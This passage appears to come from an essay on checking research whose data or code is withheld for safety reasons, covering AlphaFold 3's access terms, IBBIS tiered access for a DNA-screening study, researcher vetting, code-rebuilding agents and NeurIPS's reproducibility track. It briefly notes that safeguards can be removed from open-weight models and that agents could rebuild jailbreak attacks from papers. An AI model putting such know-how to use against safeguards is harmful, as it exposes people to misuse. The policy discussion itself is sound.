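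The server's restrictions, like the terms of the later release, had little to do with danger. Google DeepMind judged in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that the model "can be safely released", though it may have meant only through the server. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company initially justified the server as a balance between research access and commercial interests. The ban on drug-like molecules fits the commercial explanation, given Isomorphic Labs' interest in drugs. Limits meant for safety would probably have covered whatever a weapon maker would most want to predict. Reviewers can check any hosted model the same way, by asking whether its restrictions match the stated danger.

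### Releasing part and withholding the rest

When Google DeepMind eventually released AlphaFold 3, it made the code public but let researchers use the weights only on Google's terms, as BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* explains. Anyone could check whether the code matched the paper, but fewer people could check whether the trained model performed as reported.

How much a reader can learn about withheld material from the released part depends on how the authors divided it. If they publish a random tenth of a test set and withhold the rest only to keep it out of training data, the public items are a fair sample, and a reader who finds them sound can expect the others to be similar. Authors who withhold items for safety choose them because they are hazardous, so the public items are not a fair sample. Even if all 150 harmless questions in the virus benchmark are correct and clearly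 worded, a reader would still know little about the other 850.

Authors can make later tampering detectable by publishing a cryptographic digest of the private file with the paper. Anyone who gets access years later can then confirm that it is the file the authors had at publication. The digest takes almost no effort to produce and reveals nothing useful about a large file, but it does not show whether the file was any good.

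### Access through a third party

When authors host a model or release only part of their material, they or their employer decide who may see more. A developer who vets users can turn away a hostile critic and cite safety as the reason. For a biology paper published in *Science* in October 2025, an outside organisation makes that decision instead.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in the software that companies use to screen DNA orders, and ways to fix it. The researchers worked confidentially and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes. Even after the fixes, some of the data and code could still have helped an attacker.

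Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, says that the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Their advice conflicted. Some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The team then set up a system with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, which handles requests as follows:

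1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, with the aim of admitting only legitimate scientists who are doing relevant research.
3. The data and code are in several tiers according to hazard. The lowest contains low-risk summaries, the middle ones sensitive technical data, and the highest the most critical software.
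4. An approved researcher signs an agreement written for that use, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, and then receives it.

The rules also allow the material to be declassified when the risk subsides, and they provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer run the system. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and administration permanently. *Science* accepted these arrangements as a condition of publication, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

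This arrangement is the strongest of the five for verification. An approved researcher can examine the data and code, rerun the analysis and extend it, and a competitor can apply for access without asking the authors. Because access is tiered, someone with a modest question does not need the most dangerous files. The provision for declassification also addresses a common complaint about secrecy, that nobody ever ends it.

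The authors paid for the system, which could give them influence over it, although a single endowment gives them less influence than a grant they could refuse to renew. The promise of non-disclosure could also cause trouble if a researcher found a serious error but couldn't explain it without describing the restricted material. An agreement could address this by letting the committee confirm the error publicly. The system's usefulness also depends on how many qualified applicants IBBIS admits and how long they have to wait.

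The arrangement would also fit badly with the rules of the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track. The endowment is a better guarantee of long-term maintenance than most datasets have, but NeurIPS also wants quick access for a large section of the public, and the IBBIS committee is meant to keep most people out. *Science* accommodated a screened system, and NeurIPS could do the same by adding separate conditions for hazardous data.

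Few authors could copy this arrangement on their own. A doctoral student, for example, could not afford to endow a non-profit, and IBBIS, which works on biosecurity, has no reason to know much about jailbreaks. A conference, or several together, could pay one organization to hold the hazardous artifacts from all their accepted papers. This would spread the cost and let the organization's staff build up experience.

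### Deciding who is a legitimate researcher

Any such body needs a way to tell a legitimate researcher from an impostor. *Know your scientist* proposes that researchers apply for biological AI tools through their home institution, which would confirm their identity and vouch for their purpose. The tool's host would keep a list of institutions it trusts. This takes less work than investigating every applicant, and a university can discipline an employee who lies. Small companies without ethics boards or biosafety committees would need an established institution to sponsor them. Independent researchers, who do a fair amount of the work on jailbreaks, would face the same difficulty.

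Medical databases already check more than an applicant's identity. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, a British database of general practice records screens applicants, reviews their research plans and admits only genuine researchers with trustworthy funders. By contrast, GISAID, a leading site for sharing genetic sequences of influenza and coronaviruses, has users sign an agreement that doesn't cover the purpose of their research. Asking about purpose makes later misuse easier to recognise, because the host can compare what users do with their stated plans.

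Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers of access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, arguing that controlling access lowers the chance of misuse and gives the host a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. Oversight is easier for hosted models, whose operators can watch the queries, than for files, because once an approved researcher has downloaded a file, the host has little to rely on beyond the researcher's signed agreement.

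### AI agents that rebuild papers

All of these arrangements assume that rebuilding a withheld program takes skill and time, and AI is reducing both. *Paper2Code* (2025), by Seo, Baek and colleagues, presents a system of cooperating language models that reads a machine learning paper and writes a full set of code for it. Hicsonmez and colleagues give its overall replication rate as roughly 45% on a public benchmark. This rate is a score against a detailed grading scheme, not the share of papers the system fully reproduced.

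Seo and colleagues also tried running the code for five papers, fixing it by hand when it failed, and report that it needed few changes. They mainly aimed for faithful code, and they say even people find it extremely hard to get a whole program to run and reproduce a paper's results on the first attempt. The system dates from April 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so 45% is probably a low estimate of what is possible now.

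A reviewer who is unsure whether a description is complete could have an agent try to implement it and list the places where it had to guess. Gundersen and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions of the implementation in 12 of the 22 papers they examined, and an agent could point out such ambiguities while authors still have time to fix them. Agents might also compare private code with the paper and give reviewers only a report. *Paper2Code* includes a method for judging how well code matches a paper, which Hicsonmez and colleagues describe as close to human performance. They propose that programme chairs run such checks on a secure model, so that reviewers do not have to paste confidential code into a commercial chatbot.

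Attackers can use the same agents. If an agent can rebuild a jailbreak from a paper in an afternoon, describing the method fully but withholding the code delays an attacker by only an afternoon. Some commercial models will refuse to write an attack, but people can remove the safeguards from models with public weights. Withholding code used to stop people who could not program, but it will stop fewer and fewer of them.

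Agents make much less difference when the withheld material is not described in the paper's text. An agent may be able to work out a redacted step, but it cannot read it, and it cannot repeat laboratory measurements. Using one to train a large model still means paying for the computing. As withholding code becomes less protective, authors with a dangerous method will have more reason to redact key steps from the paper, and agents working from the text will be of little help in checking those results. Checks by a committee or a third party with access to the full method would then matter more than they do now.

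### The 2026 reproducibility track at NeurIPS

Checking other people's results has long been poorly rewarded because a reproduction is by definition not new. This year NeurIPS has given it an official track for the first time by absorbing the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Pineau started in 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* states that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

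NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers submissions about any paper published since 2025 at a top machine learning conference or journal. A submission can report that a result was reproduced fully, partly or not at all, and can also test whether it holds in new settings. NeurIPS also welcomes studies of many papers, tools for reproduction, and work that uses or evaluates AI systems for replicating papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each submission. A committee then checks that it suits the reproducibility track, and the authors present it in Sydney alongside the main programme, but it does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

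The starting date rules out studies of only the six well-known papers with withheld material, which conferences accepted between 2020 and 2024. For newer papers, the track gives outsiders a reason to test results published without code. A researcher who rebuilt a withheld model from its description and got different numbers would have a prominent place to report the difference.

That researcher might also publish what the original authors had withheld. NeurIPS strongly recommends that authors in this track share their code and store it in the Software Heritage Archive, which is permanent. This is sensible for most reproductions because links break quickly. But archiving a rebuilt attack would keep a working copy online permanently, and the call has no separate advice for that case. Because sharing is only a recommendation, the researcher could archive the scoring code and the results and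 leave the attack out.
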